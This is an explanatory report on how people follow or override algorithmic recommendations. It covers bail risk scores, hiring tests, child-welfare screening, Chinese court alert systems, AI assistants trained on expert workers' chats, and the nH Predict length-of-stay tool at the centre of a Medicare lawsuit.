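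The PSA may also have been a weak predictor in Dane County. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final results, reports that people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones. The PSA did change decisions. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, for instance, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA half faced new charges or arrests, against 27% in the other half, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

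Griffin and colleagues suggest another reason, which would apply even to a perfect predictor. They estimate that cash bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. Of the rest, some would misbehave and others would not, whatever the court decided. A more accurate score could still spare harmless people the cost of bail, but it could not prevent much misconduct.

The latest results come from a similar trial in Utah. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from that trial, in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about 65% of cases, but judges chose it in only 18% of cases without the PSA and 24% with it. The Utah judges were much harsher than the algorithm, whereas those in Wisconsin were more lenient than it.

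Whether the PSA improved their decisions depends on how much harm one attributes to cash bail itself. The more harmful one considers bail, the better the decisions made with the PSA look. Imai and colleagues argue that a score should also account for the effect of bail. Two defendants may have the same risk of a new arrest if they go free, but bail might prevent the arrest for one and make no difference for the other. An ordinary risk score treats these two defendants alike. The paper's proposed "triage score" would distinguish them, but nobody has yet built one for a court to use.

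### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. Half of all workers left within about 99 days, so the firms were keen to hire people who would stay. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, who had stayed 18 days longer than reds.

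The researchers counted an exception when a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. At the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these workers made up for it by being more productive. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something good about an applicant, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers.

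The data do not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues try to limit this problem but cannot remove it. Their result is also about managers' overall records, so some individual exceptions may have been excellent. Among the bail judges, Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between how often judges overruled the algorithm and how well they did, so the hiring result may not justify a cap on the number of overrides.

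### Hotline workers and a faulty score

The Allegheny child protection hotline uses a tool that rates each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, an investigation is "mandatory". Xu treats these investigations as automatic. But according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a worker could still close such a report if a supervisor approved, which makes the rule a soft limit.

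After the tool was introduced in August 2016, a software fault caused some database searches to return zero when they should have found records, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete histories. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

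This is encouraging, but most of the scores on screen were equal or close to the right ones. A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the tool should have produced, so the comparison shows that workers resisted faulty calculations but doesn't show whether they made the best decision for each child.

### Why some overrides help and others do not

Private information probably explains much of the difference. A hotline worker has heard the caller and can look up the family's records, so a score that leaves out part of the family's history may look wrong at once. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives errors in the data and unusual facts as reasons to let a person override a rule. A person can often recognise either from the case in front of them. Predicting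 which of two ordinary defendants will miss a court date is much harder, and there an algorithm has the advantage of thousands of past cases. People may therefore be good at noticing when a score is based on wrong facts but poor at improving one based on correct facts.

Incentives also affect whether judges follow a recommendation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may face public anger, while few people notice when a harmless person is jailed. Albright found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because they reduced judges' liability for mistakes. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon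 afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Public pressure can therefore make judges follow an algorithm more often without making their decisions more accurate.

Many officials also get little feedback. A judge never learns whether a detained defendant would have appeared for trial. The hiring managers were mostly recruiters who didn't run the daily work, so they may not have seen how their choices turned out. But hotline workers often lack feedback too, and they still resisted faulty scores. A worker can notice that a record is missing without knowing what happened to earlier families, so feedback probably matters more for judging ordinary risk than for catching such errors.

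Finally, officials may have goals that the score leaves out. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they systematically departed from it. Many people would defend that choice because youth reduces blame. The paper also reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which is much harder to defend. A measure of predictive accuracy could count both as errors. Judging overrides by accuracy was reasonable in the mid-Atlantic city, because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But hotline workers and sentencing judges have several legitimate aims, so an override that makes the prediction worse may still be the right decision.

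An agency could learn more about its overrides by asking officials to record whether they doubted the data, knew an extra fact or had a different goal. It could then check the first two kinds of override against later events, and set a policy on which other goals to allow.

### Chinese courts that flag unusual judgments

The American scores predict what will happen to a person or what the person will do. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes software in some Chinese courts that instead compares a judge's draft with earlier judgments. Judges must first search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects. If the draft departs from earlier rulings or from administrative guidelines, the system issues an alert, and on some platforms it also proposes a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead.

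Like the Allegheny rule, this alert is a soft limit that involves a superior. Later events can show that a risk score was wrong, but an alert shows only that a judgment differs from earlier ones. If earlier judges were too harsh, the system will flag a judge who gives the right sentence.

The courts argue that these systems promote equal treatment. Two people who steal the same amount in similar circumstances should not get very different sentences because they came before different judges. An alert can remind a judge of a precedent they missed, and it makes carelessness or favouritism harder to hide. Chinese courts also handle millions of cases a year, far more than senior judges could check by reading every draft.

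Critics see the system as a way to control judges. Luo argues that the Communist Party has long regarded judicial discretion as a political risk, and quotes a provincial high court that described a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Internal court authorities often define which cases count as similar, so they can influence results without changing the law. Luo also reports that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. In Jiangsu province, judges described a platform that drafts whole judgments as offering "multiple-choice justice". This evidence comes from fieldwork and documents, so it shows fairly well how the pressure works but not how often an alert changes a sentence.

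Alerts could also create more conformity than anyone intended. Suppose sentences for a certain theft range from 8 to 16 months, and the system flags anything outside 9 to 15. If judges avoid the alerts, next year's sentences will range from 9 to 15 months, and a system that again flags the extremes will narrow the range further. Sentences then become more consistent every year, even if 8 months was the right sentence for some defendants.

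Equal treatment is a reason to show the alert to the judge, but a weaker reason to involve the leadership. An alert that only the judge sees would still point out the earlier cases. It would do less to catch corruption, but would also give superiors less power over ordinary judgments.

### What the Shanghai figures show

Shanghai's "206" system supports prosecutors and judges in decisions from detention to sentencing. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect, to find similar cases and recommend a sentence. Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report that cases with AI support took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

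The system may have caused these differences, but prosecutors may also have used it more often in simple cases, which are quicker and easier to agree on. If judges accepted 90% of recommendations in simple cases and 50% in complex ones, with or without AI, the whole gap in acceptance rates would appear if about 65% of the AI-supported cases were simple, compared with 39% of the others. If prosecutors adopted the system gradually, other changes in the courts over the same period could also have affected the figures.

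Even if the system made judges more likely to accept prosecutors' recommendations, that would not show that the sentences were better. Judges can use the same system, so a prosecutor and a judge may agree because both have seen the same number. A fairer test would assign the system to cases at random and ask experienced judges to assess the sentences without knowing which cases had AI support.

Wu and Lin found that prosecutors struggle to depart from a recommended sentence once they have seen it, even when the facts warrant a different one. Prosecutors may also show the system's prediction to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it, so they cannot point out a missing fact or a poor comparison. Wu and Lin suggest giving the defence access and having judges form an opinion before they consult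 the AI.

They also worry that prosecutors and judges can blame the system for mistakes. The Supreme People's Court had addressed that concern in a December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, which says that judges decide cases and are ultimately responsible for their decisions. The rule leaves judges less room to blame the software, but it may also make them more reluctant to depart from it. If a judge ignores an alert and turns out to be wrong, the alert is on file, while a judge who follows it can point to many similar judgments. If the leadership can also block the departure, the judge is responsible for a decision that someone else largely controls.

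## Systems that learn from skilled people and advise others

The software in Chinese courts compares each judge with earlier judges, whether or not those judges were skilled. A more selective system would learn from the most skilled people in a job and pass their methods on to everyone else. Such a system usually gives plain advice, and its supporters see it as a way to use AI without replacing human judgement.

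### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Skilled people know things that the data do not record.
2. An algorithm can work out their methods from what they do.
3. Other people do better work once they learn these methods.
4. Those people keep their own skill and stay responsible for the decision.

The conclusion is that organisations should use AI to spread good judgement, not to take over from it.

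Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, argue that records of doctors' orders or drivers' movements contain knowledge built up by many workers, and propose turning it into short tips. They give the example of experienced doctors, who have learned to order laboratory tests early in a visit to avoid delays, a rule that is easy to explain but takes a long time to discover alone. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, argue that a language model can also pass on knowledge that people cannot easily put into words, because it can pick up a good worker's habits from examples. The economist David Autor argues that generative AI could let more people do work that now requires an expert.

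An algorithm that learns from skilled people can copy only the part of their skill that depends on recorded facts. Suppose the best doctor in a hospital orders a certain test early only for patients who look pale. If the records include the test but not the patient's colour, the algorithm may recommend ordering it early for every patient. This is a good reason to offer the algorithm's recommendation as advice, since a colleague who reads it can also look at the patient.

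### How an algorithm picks a tip

Bastani and colleagues tested machine-generated tips with a computer game about running a kitchen. The player assigns chopping, cooking and plating to three virtual workers and tries to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Cooking a burger takes the chef 4 steps, the sous-chef (the chef's deputy) 8 and the server 12, but the server is the fastest at plating. In the harder version, the chef leaves after two rounds, and the player plays four more with the other two workers.

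The researchers first recorded 172 people playing this version without advice on how to cope after the chef left. Separately, a computer practised the game until it played well, and learned to estimate two numbers for any situation s:

- V(s) is the fewest further steps in which anyone could finish the game.
- Q(s, a) is the fewest further steps if the player's next move is a.

(The paper uses rewards, which are these numbers with a minus sign.) The number of steps lost by a move is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the best move. The steps lost over a game add up to exactly the number by which the player missed the best possible result, because Q for any move equals the time it takes plus V for the situation it leads to, so the values of V in between cancel out.

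A tip tells the player to make a certain move in a certain kind of situation. Its score is the total, over all recorded moves to which it applies, of

Q(s, the player's move) − Q(s, the tip's move).

The algorithm scores every candidate tip and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose that in 60 of 100 recorded games the player makes a plating mistake that adds 1 step, and in 30 games the player leaves the server idle when doing so adds 4 steps. Correcting the plating would save 60 steps in total and using the server would save 120, so the algorithm picks the tip about the server, even though the plating mistake is twice as common.

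Bastani and colleagues used only the records of the weakest quarter of players, who had the most to gain. They dropped tips that rarely applied or often disagreed with the computer's play. They also merged detailed rules into short sentences, because people in pilot studies could not follow complicated ones.

The score is approximate because it assumes that players who follow the tip will otherwise meet the same situations as before. But a new move can take them into situations they have never seen, where they may make new mistakes.

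### Results from the kitchen

The main experiment randomly divided 1,011 new players of the harder version into four groups. The first group got no tip for the rounds without the chef, and the second got the algorithm's tip. The third got the tip that experienced players most often chose from a list when asked what would help newcomers. The fourth got a tip from a simpler algorithm, which looked for the most frequent differences between people's play and the best play, without considering how much each one hurt performance. An earlier version of the study, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, gives the average results.

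| Source of the tip | Tip | Average steps in the last round | Players who reached the minimum of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 37.82 | Under 1% |
| Experienced players | Server should cook once | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Simpler algorithm | Sous-chef should plate twice | 38.37 | Under 1% |
| Main algorithm | Server should cook twice | 37.14 | 19% |

The algorithm's tip worked best, but the average player saved only 0.68 steps, while the algorithm had predicted a saving of 2.32 for a tip that players followed. Most of the benefit seems to have gone to a minority. If 19% of the group finished in 34 steps, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, which is no better than the group without a tip. (The 19% were probably better players to begin with, so the others may still have gained a little.)

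Many players distrusted the tip because they had just learned that the server cooks slowly. One wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive". The share of players who followed the tip more than doubled over the four rounds. Players who received the tip also learned parts of the best strategy that nobody had told them, such as having the server chop once.

The experienced players' tip was popular but wrong, because nobody can finish in 34 steps if the server cooks only once. Even the best experienced players chose it. They had realized that the server needed to cook more than before, but not how much more. People without any tip also tended to have the server cook once, so the tip mostly matched what players would have done anyway.

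### Why a correct tip made players slower

The tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" is part of the best strategy, but players who received it did worse than players who received no tip. Bastani and colleagues explain that the advice concerns the end of the game and doesn't address the main bottleneck, which is cooking. The sous-chef has time to plate two burgers only if the server has cooked two, which the tip doesn't mention. A player who adds plating while the sous-chef still does most of the cooking gives more work to the busiest worker.

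An expert's habits may depend on each other, so a beginner who copies only one of them may do worse than a beginner who copies none. Any system that extracts one habit from a skilled person's work and recommends it to others carries this risk.

Higher compliance did little to improve performance. In a follow-up with 1,496 players, the researchers paid some of them to follow the main algorithm's tip in the first two rounds without the chef. In the last round, after the payments had stopped, compliance was still 18% higher than among players who had only seen the tip, but they finished just 0.4 steps sooner. Another group was also told that high-performing players had followed the tip. Their compliance was 13% higher, but they were no faster. A hard limit that forced the server to cook twice would therefore probably have helped less than the algorithm predicted. In the wildfire game, by contrast,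 the AI narrowed the choice at every step, so players did not have to work out the rest of the strategy themselves.

The kitchen experiment supports the idea that short advice can improve people's work. It provides little evidence that an algorithm can infer skilled people's methods. The winning strategy came from a computer that practised the game, and the human records only showed where weak players went wrong. When the researchers asked experienced people for advice, the advice was worse. The game also gives the player no private information.

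The 2021 version suggests a design closer to the argument, for work such as driving or healthcare, where algorithms may be less reliable than people. The algorithm would estimate how top workers behave and use that estimate instead of the computer's strategy. The kitchen experiment didn't test this design.

### An assistant trained on the best agents' chats

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied 5,172 customer service agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. The company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Its makers trained it further on past chats, labelled by how well they had gone, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who tended, for example, to ask more questions before offering a solution. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents. Only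 the agents saw the suggestions, and they could edit or ignore them.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour. The gain was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

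Managers chose who got access first, so the agents with the assistant may have differed from the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's results before and after access with those of agents who did not yet have it, which removes the effect of any fixed differences between agents. A small randomised pilot gave similar results. The productivity gain is therefore fairly well supported.

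It is less certain that the gain came from the best agents' habits. Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones after the assistant arrived, which fits that explanation. But the assistant also supplied fluent English and the right document, and a language model could do both without learning from the best agents. A fair test would compare the assistant with a version trained on average agents' chats.

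Agents in the study also seem to have learned from the assistant. When it went down without warning, they still worked faster than they had before they first used it, and the effect was largest for those who had followed its suggestions most closely. This may not hold in every job, since some doctors appear to have become worse at unaided work after using AI.

### Advice that made the best agents worse

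Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a randomised trial of a similar assistant in early 2024. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job, about half of whom got the assistant. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. They used the assistant in about a fifth of their chats.

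On average, access to the assistant made agents 7.9% faster at identifying the problem and raised their ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It did not change how many customers came back with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant gave agents no new powers, so agents still couldn't give refunds that the rules prohibited.

The effects varied widely around these averages. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had been rated lowest before the trial, and fell by 0.28 points for the fifth rated highest. Repeat contacts also increased slightly for the highest-rated group. These agents used the assistant about half as often as the lowest-rated group, so they were not relying on it too much. The paper's explanation is that the assistant disrupted their way of working. Agents handle several chats at once, and when the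 best agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats and replied more slowly. The evidence for the extra time in other chats is weak (p < 0.1), but the slower replies are better established.

The assistant's estimated effect on the lowest-rated agents may be too high. Ni and colleagues grouped agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the trial, and some people in the bottom group had probably just had a bad month, from which agents usually recover without help. Yet bottom-group agents with the assistant improved by 0.80 points, about the same as its estimated effect, which implies, surprisingly, that similar agents without it did not recover at all. The same problem could exaggerate the estimated loss among the highest-rated agents.

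Even so, both studies found that the assistant helped weaker agents most and slightly reduced the quality of the best agents' work. This would make sense if its advice is roughly as good as a competent colleague's. The finding also suggests that a company should not push its best agents to follow the advice, and should perhaps let them turn it off. Alibaba trained its assistant on service chats, apparently without favouring those of the best agents, and the weakest agents still gained, which is another reason to doubt that top performers' habits explain the whole benefit.

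### Packers who choose a bigger box

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed the work.

They divide these overrides into two types. In the first, packers had better information than the algorithm and therefore a better solution. In the second, packers could not carry out the instruction exactly, or did not want to. For example, a person may need several attempts to fit items into a small box the way the computer arranged them, and using a larger box is quicker.

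The researchers trained a model to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, the share of these packages that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%.

Here the algorithm learned to predict when ordinary workers would depart from its instructions. This is easier than copying expertise, because the system does not have to predict why people depart. But the reason still matters in other settings. If packers choose bigger boxes because the small ones are too fiddly, telling them to use a bigger box saves time but uses more cardboard and lorry space. If bail judges depart from a score because of prejudice, a system that learned to anticipate their departures would build the prejudice into its recommendations. An organisation should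 therefore check that overrides improve results before it teaches an algorithm to accommodate them.

### When a model of the expert beats the expert

The argument rests on the assumption that an algorithm that learns from experts will end up advising people. Psychologists found decades ago that such an algorithm can also outperform the experts it copies.

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg published a study of 29 clinical psychologists who had used scores from a personality questionnaire to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the scores to predict that psychologist's judgements, without using the true diagnoses. These formulas were on average more accurate than the psychologists, with a correlation of 0.31 with the true diagnosis against 0.28. The psychologist Robyn Dawes collected similar results in 1979. For instance, when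 students predicted other students' grades, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while the predictions of models fitted to their judgements had a correlation of 0.50.

A formula that copies a psychologist's judgments can outperform the psychologist because it always gives identical patients the same answer, while a tired or distracted psychologist may judge them differently.

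A little algebra shows when the expert should still win. Put all the quantities on a standard scale and write the expert's judgement as

J = 0.8M + 0.6e,

where M is the prediction of the expert's own model and e is everything else that affects the judgement. Suppose M has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, and e has a correlation of c. The expert's correlation with the truth is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6c = 0.4 + 0.6c. If e is pure noise, c is zero and the expert scores 0.4, worse than the model's 0.5. The expert wins only if c is above about 0.17, which means that the departures from the model must contain enough private information to make up for the noise.

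Goldberg's psychologists saw only the questionnaire scores that the formula used, so they had no private information to contribute. A doctor who examines the patient may have plenty, so the studies don't show that models beat experts everywhere. They do weaken the claim that learning from people is an alternative to replacing them. The same formula can advise a beginner or make the decision with nobody present, and the organisation has to choose which.

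Dawes also found that the experts' own weights were often not worth copying. For Goldberg's patients, a formula that gave every questionnaire score equal weight reached 0.34, and one fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. An organisation with reliable records of outcomes can usually learn more from them than from its experts' opinions.

A model of an expert could also serve as a guardrail for that expert. If a psychologist's rating differed sharply from their usual ratings of similar patients, the system could ask for a reason. The psychologist could then keep a rating based on something seen in the interview or correct one caused by fatigue. This soft limit would target e directly, but researchers would have to test whether people can tell the two cases apart.

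### Game players who taught scientists

Foldit, an online game that the University of Washington released in 2008, is probably the best example of an attempt to learn from skilled people's strategies. Players fold a protein on screen to get the best score, and they can save and share their methods as small programs called recipes. In 2011, Firas Khatib and colleagues reported that players had written more than 5,000 recipes, and that one of the most popular closely resembled an unpublished algorithm that scientists had developed independently. The players had discovered a good method, and others could copy it because they had written it down.

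Human players' advantage at predicting protein structures did not last. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main prediction contest by a wide margin, with many predictions about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It had learned mainly from structures and genetic sequences that scientists had collected over decades, not from players' strategies for solving the puzzle.

In Quantum Moves, a game from Aarhus University, players moved a simulated atom as fast as possible without disturbing it. A 2016 paper in *Nature* reported that players found better solutions than the best computer methods. The physicist Dries Sels later showed that a simple algorithm outperformed the players. The original researchers then found an error in their own code and retracted the paper in 2020. Anyone who claims that human intuition adds something to an algorithm should first check that the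 algorithm works properly and that no simple alternative does better.

### Grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero

A machine that is better than the experts can teach them. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had found concepts inside it that grandmasters could learn. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity and kept those that were rare in human play and that a weaker version of the system could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's choices. All four did better when they tried new positions afterward.

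Four players are too few to show how large or lasting the improvement is, but the result suggests that even the best people in a field can learn from a system that did not learn from them. The kitchen tip also passed on a strategy that the computer had found and experienced players had missed.

This kind of teaching fits the premises about improving people's work and preserving their skill, but not the claim that experts have knowledge the machine lacks. People play chess for its own sake, so a better machine is no reason to stop. A hospital or call centre has less reason to train people to do work that software already does better and more cheaply, unless it needs them when the software fails or when a case involves information the software lacks.

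### Who gains when a company copies its experts

In the American call-centre study, the agents whose chats counted most in training the assistant gained least from it. Suppose a top agent resolves 3 problems an hour and a beginner 1.5. If the assistant raises the beginner's rate by 30%, to 1.95, the top agent does the work of about 1.5 beginners instead of 2. The top agent works as well as before, but the company would lose less if he or she left, which weakens any request for a raise.

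Beginners probably do better, since an agent who becomes faster should earn more unless the company raises its targets. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats per hour, make up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. After the company introduced the assistant, fewer new agents left their jobs and customers were more polite. The study has no data on wages, so it cannot show how the company and its workers shared the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that companies may eventually use more powerful AI to replace the agents altogether. At Alibaba, customers already talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it cannot solve the problem.

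People often receive little when their work is used to train a system. The 172 kitchen players whose records produced the winning tip earned $279.55 in total, mostly in small bonuses for their own play. Foldit's players were volunteers, though scientists named them collectively as co-authors on some papers. An employee's wage may already cover the company's right to use recorded chats, but most employees agreed to that wage before anyone could turn the recordings into a substitute for their skill.

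The company also has a practical reason to pay its best agents for what the assistant learns from them. The top agents in the American study followed the assistant more and more over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have less to learn from when new problems appear. The company could let its best agents handle unfamiliar problems without suggestions and pay them a bonus whenever one of their solutions goes into the training data.

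## Predicted lengths of stay in US Medicare insurance

The customer service agents who used an AI assistant could ignore its suggestions. Former case managers at naviHealth, a company that manages rehabilitation care for US health insurers, say they risked their jobs if they departed too often from an algorithm's predicted lengths of stay. The company says that doctors make every decision to refuse care and do not rely on the prediction. These accounts could both be true, because a doctor can sign every refusal while the algorithm influences when a refusal is considered and how much staff risk by asking for more time.

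Medicare is US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. In 2023, more than 31 million of them had a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the coverage with public money. After a three-day hospital stay, traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home. A private plan earns more if the patient leaves sooner. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, bought naviHealth in 2020.

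There is a reasonable case for managing these stays. Nursing homes used to profit from keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

In a 2023 series reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT describe NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems, and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software finds similar people in a database of 6 million patients and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. For Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, it estimated 16.6 days.

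An estimate like this describes a typical patient. If half of similar patients need more than 17 days, a 17-day estimate can be accurate, but ending payment on day 17 is still too early for that half. Past stays also depend on more than health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave because they can't afford to stay, and the algorithm learns from those stays. NaviHealth has not published any test of the algorithm's accuracy.

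The software makes its main estimate when the patient arrives at the nursing home. If the patient later gets pneumonia, the staff know about it but the estimate does not include it. Private information of this kind would justify leaving the decision to a person.

### From an estimate to a refusal

Officially, the case manager uses the prediction to help choose a date for reviewing the patient's progress. By that date, they collect the nursing home's records and either approve more days or refer the case to a naviHealth doctor, who alone can refuse them. Case managers can therefore override the prediction only in the patient's favour, much like Spanish police officers using VioGén.

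Former employees told Ross and Herman that, in practice, NaviHealth had them time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the algorithm projected. They said managers questioned attempts to extend a stay and asked whether employees who repeatedly sought extensions needed retraining. If a nurse thought it was unsafe for a patient to leave, a training document suggested replying that the projection came from similar patients and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth says the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes.

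A naviHealth doctor also cited the predicted 16.6 days when asserting that Walter no longer qualified, two days before her insurer (a naviHealth client, not UnitedHealth) refused further payment. She still could not dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. A judge later called the decision to stop paying "at best, speculative" and ruled that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

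### A margin of 3%, then 1%

Internal documents show that in 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%.

On a single 20-day stay, 3% is a little over 14 hours and 1% is less than five hours, so neither is enough for one extra day of care.

However, the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. One case manager had 27 patients. If the algorithm predicted 20 days for each of them, the total would be 540 days and the 1% margin would be 5.4 days for the whole group. A nursing home association told the Senate about a patient who needed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond the predicted discharge, which is about three times that margin.

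As in Kleiner's result on fixed totals, a case manager could still give extra days to the sickest patients and offset them with shorter stays for those who recover quickly. But this works only if the total is about right and managers don't question each extension separately.

Even a case manager who judged every patient correctly would often miss the target, so the only dependable way to meet it is to make stays fit the prediction. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, and the time patients need varies around its estimate with a standard deviation of 7 days. The average for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 days. By chance alone, the group would exceed the 1% margin about 44% of the time and the 3% margin about a third of the time.

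The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it sounds. The 2023 target counted "short stays", in which patients went home early or soon returned to hospital, while the 2022 document did not mention them. A patient who leaves after 5 days instead of 20 offsets 15 extra days used by other patients. However, counting short stays also means that the measure improves when a patient has to go back to hospital, which is strange.

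NaviHealth told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several measures of performance and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said the company held her personally to the target. She said it fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. The documents show that the target existed, but it is less certain how strictly managers enforced it, because that evidence comes from a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous.

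### UnitedHealth's reply and the Lokken lawsuit

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of nH Predict in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It calls nH Predict a "care support tool" that helps families and staff plan for discharge, for instance by arranging home care in time. It acknowledges that case managers use the tool to help set review dates, but says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. It says that about 122 doctors make all refusals, applying Medicare's criteria to each patient "without relying on nH Predict".

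The memorandum is part of *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the algorithm in place of doctors.

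In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two surviving contract claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the outcome may depend on what counts as a physician making a decision.

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determines coverage. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a March ruling on which documents UnitedHealth must hand over, expressly leaves the question open. It requires the company to produce documents on how the tool works, whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff involved. UnitedHealth can keep the source code and underlying data private.

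The March order also mentions a Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's refusals of care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Senate staff made this finding, not a court. It also doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because naviHealth brought its own reviewers and rules. One rule barred front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in nursing homes. Those requests went straight to doctors, who usually refused them, according to two employees.

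In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. In September, the court postponed one deadline and invited proposals to move others, so the trial may come later. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, had listed no ruling on the merits as of September 18.

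### Why 90% is not the error rate

The complaint alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. According to Potter, the 90% error rate that many articles attribute to nH Predict comes from this complaint.

If these figures are right, patients appeal 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800 refusals, so the share that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98% of the total.

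Figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole narrow the range only slightly. In 2023, insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation (approval before treatment). Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Appeals therefore reversed about 10% of all refusals, and about 88% were never appealed.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is likely to be higher than the overall error rate. But many patients with good cases are too ill to appeal, or don't know that they can. A reversal may also rest on records the insurer had not seen, in which case the first decision was wrong but not necessarily careless.

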